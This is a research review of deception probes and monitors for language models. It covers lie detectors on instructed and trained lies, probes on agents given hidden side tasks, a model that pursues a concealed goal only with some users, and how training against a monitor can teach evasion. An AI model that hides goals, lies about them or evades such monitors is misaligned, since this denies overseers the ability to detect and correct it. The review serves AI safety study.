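Cooney and colleagues tested 31 open models with 2 billion to one trillion parameters. They asked each model trivia questions with instructions to be honest or to lie, and kept only the questions it answered correctly without those instructions. Their four lie detectors were a language model that read the text and reasoning, a probe on the answer, a probe on the model's reply when asked whether it had lied, and a classifier that used the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" to 50 unrelated questions.

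The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers left unflagged. It rose with general capability for all four detectors, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. These signals therefore strengthened with capability, at least for lies the researchers had requested.

The detectors did much worse on lies that models had been trained to tell. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide something, such as an assumption about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. They kept only denials where the model's written reasoning contradicted the denial. The table gives the median results for these trained lies and for instructed lies by the same Qwen models.

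| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, instructed | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply about lying | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Probabilities on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probe on the answer still scored lies above honest answers fairly often, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance, so the threshold that Cooney and colleagues had set on ordinary responses worked poorly for these models. Better thresholds would recover some of the loss, but the probe's ranking also got worse, as its lower AUROC shows. The language model that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

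Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results with more training data and larger probes. They collected 163,016 transcripts of honest and false statements, and tested probes on nine open models, including Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters and Moonshot's Kimi K3. In one test, agents worked on an ordinary task, and some also had instructions to do a hidden side task. After each tool call, the researchers asked whether the agent had done anything the user had not requested. They inserted "No" and then "Yes" as its reply and used the difference between the two probe scores.

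Nearly every probe improved with model size, and each scored far lower on the smallest model of its family. On the largest models, most AUROCs were above 0.90. The best probe on the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a monitor using Kimi K3 did.

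The comparison may favour the probes. The agents had read an instruction to pursue the side task, which could leave a trace in their hidden states, while the text monitors could not see the agents' system prompts. An agent that misbehaves without such an instruction might be harder for a probe to detect. The researchers also set the 1% threshold on the test data itself, which an operator cannot do for future runs.

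Even a false-positive rate of 1% may be too high when misconduct is rare. If 100 of a million steps are harmful and a probe catches 90 of them, it will also flag about 10,000 harmless steps, so fewer than 1% of the steps it flags will be harmful. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

They also tested eight models trained to hide a goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Their most flexible probe had a median AUROC of 0.908. Asking the model whether it had answered truthfully, then comparing the probabilities of an admission and a denial, gave a median of 0.913. In a separate test with misleading hints, the probe clearly outperformed this simpler method on Qwen3.5 2B, but both scored near the maximum on models with 9 billion parameters or more. Deception probes can therefore improve as models grow while adding less to what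 token probabilities already show. In the agent tests, though, the best probes still beat the simpler method on the largest models.

What a model represents as true can also depend on the context. One of the eight models promoted a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers but behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the model's denials of this goal to enterprise customers, at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but flagged only 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, in the free setting, the model may not "believe" it has the goal. An audit in one setting could therefore miss a goal that affects behaviour in another.

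Training a model against a monitor may also degrade that monitor, because the model can learn to avoid detection without changing the behaviour the monitor is meant to catch.

### What is known about frontier models

Anyone with suitable hardware can read the token probabilities and hidden states of an open-weight model. Some closed models' interfaces return token probabilities, but only the developer and people it gives access can read the hidden states. Outside researchers therefore usually cannot check how well a probe works on the most capable closed models.

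Bakker and Louizos cite work on production probes for Google's Gemini as evidence that probes on hidden states already help prevent misuse of publicly available models. This shows that such monitoring is practical, but success at detecting harmful requests isn't evidence that a probe could find the model's own errors.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models are commonly used to monitor agents by reading the agents' actions, written reasoning or both. It also reports that in AISI's tests of frontier models before release, many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. This is a warning about oversight in general, but it does not come from measuring token entropy or error probes.

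Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the monitoring of the company's internal AI use into checks that run afterwards and measures that can block an action, including classifiers. A classifier can use text, hidden states or both, so these categories do not show how much the company relies on white-box signals.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of the evaluation organisation METR assessed Anthropic's case that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because of their safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public report also led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was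 weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. It also covers the company's safeguards as a whole, so it does not show that white-box signals are failing. But if limited capability is the main reason risk is low, overseers will have to rely more on monitoring as models improve.

Public research on deception probes now includes open models with about a trillion parameters, and Li and colleagues tested token probabilities on web research agents of that size. Evidence on probes for a model's own errors comes from smaller, older models. Yuan and colleagues tested models only up to Qwen2.5 72B, which Alibaba released in 2024. Developers of closed models could extend these comparisons without releasing hidden states by publishing, for each new model, how many errors their probes catch at a fixed false-alarm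 rate.
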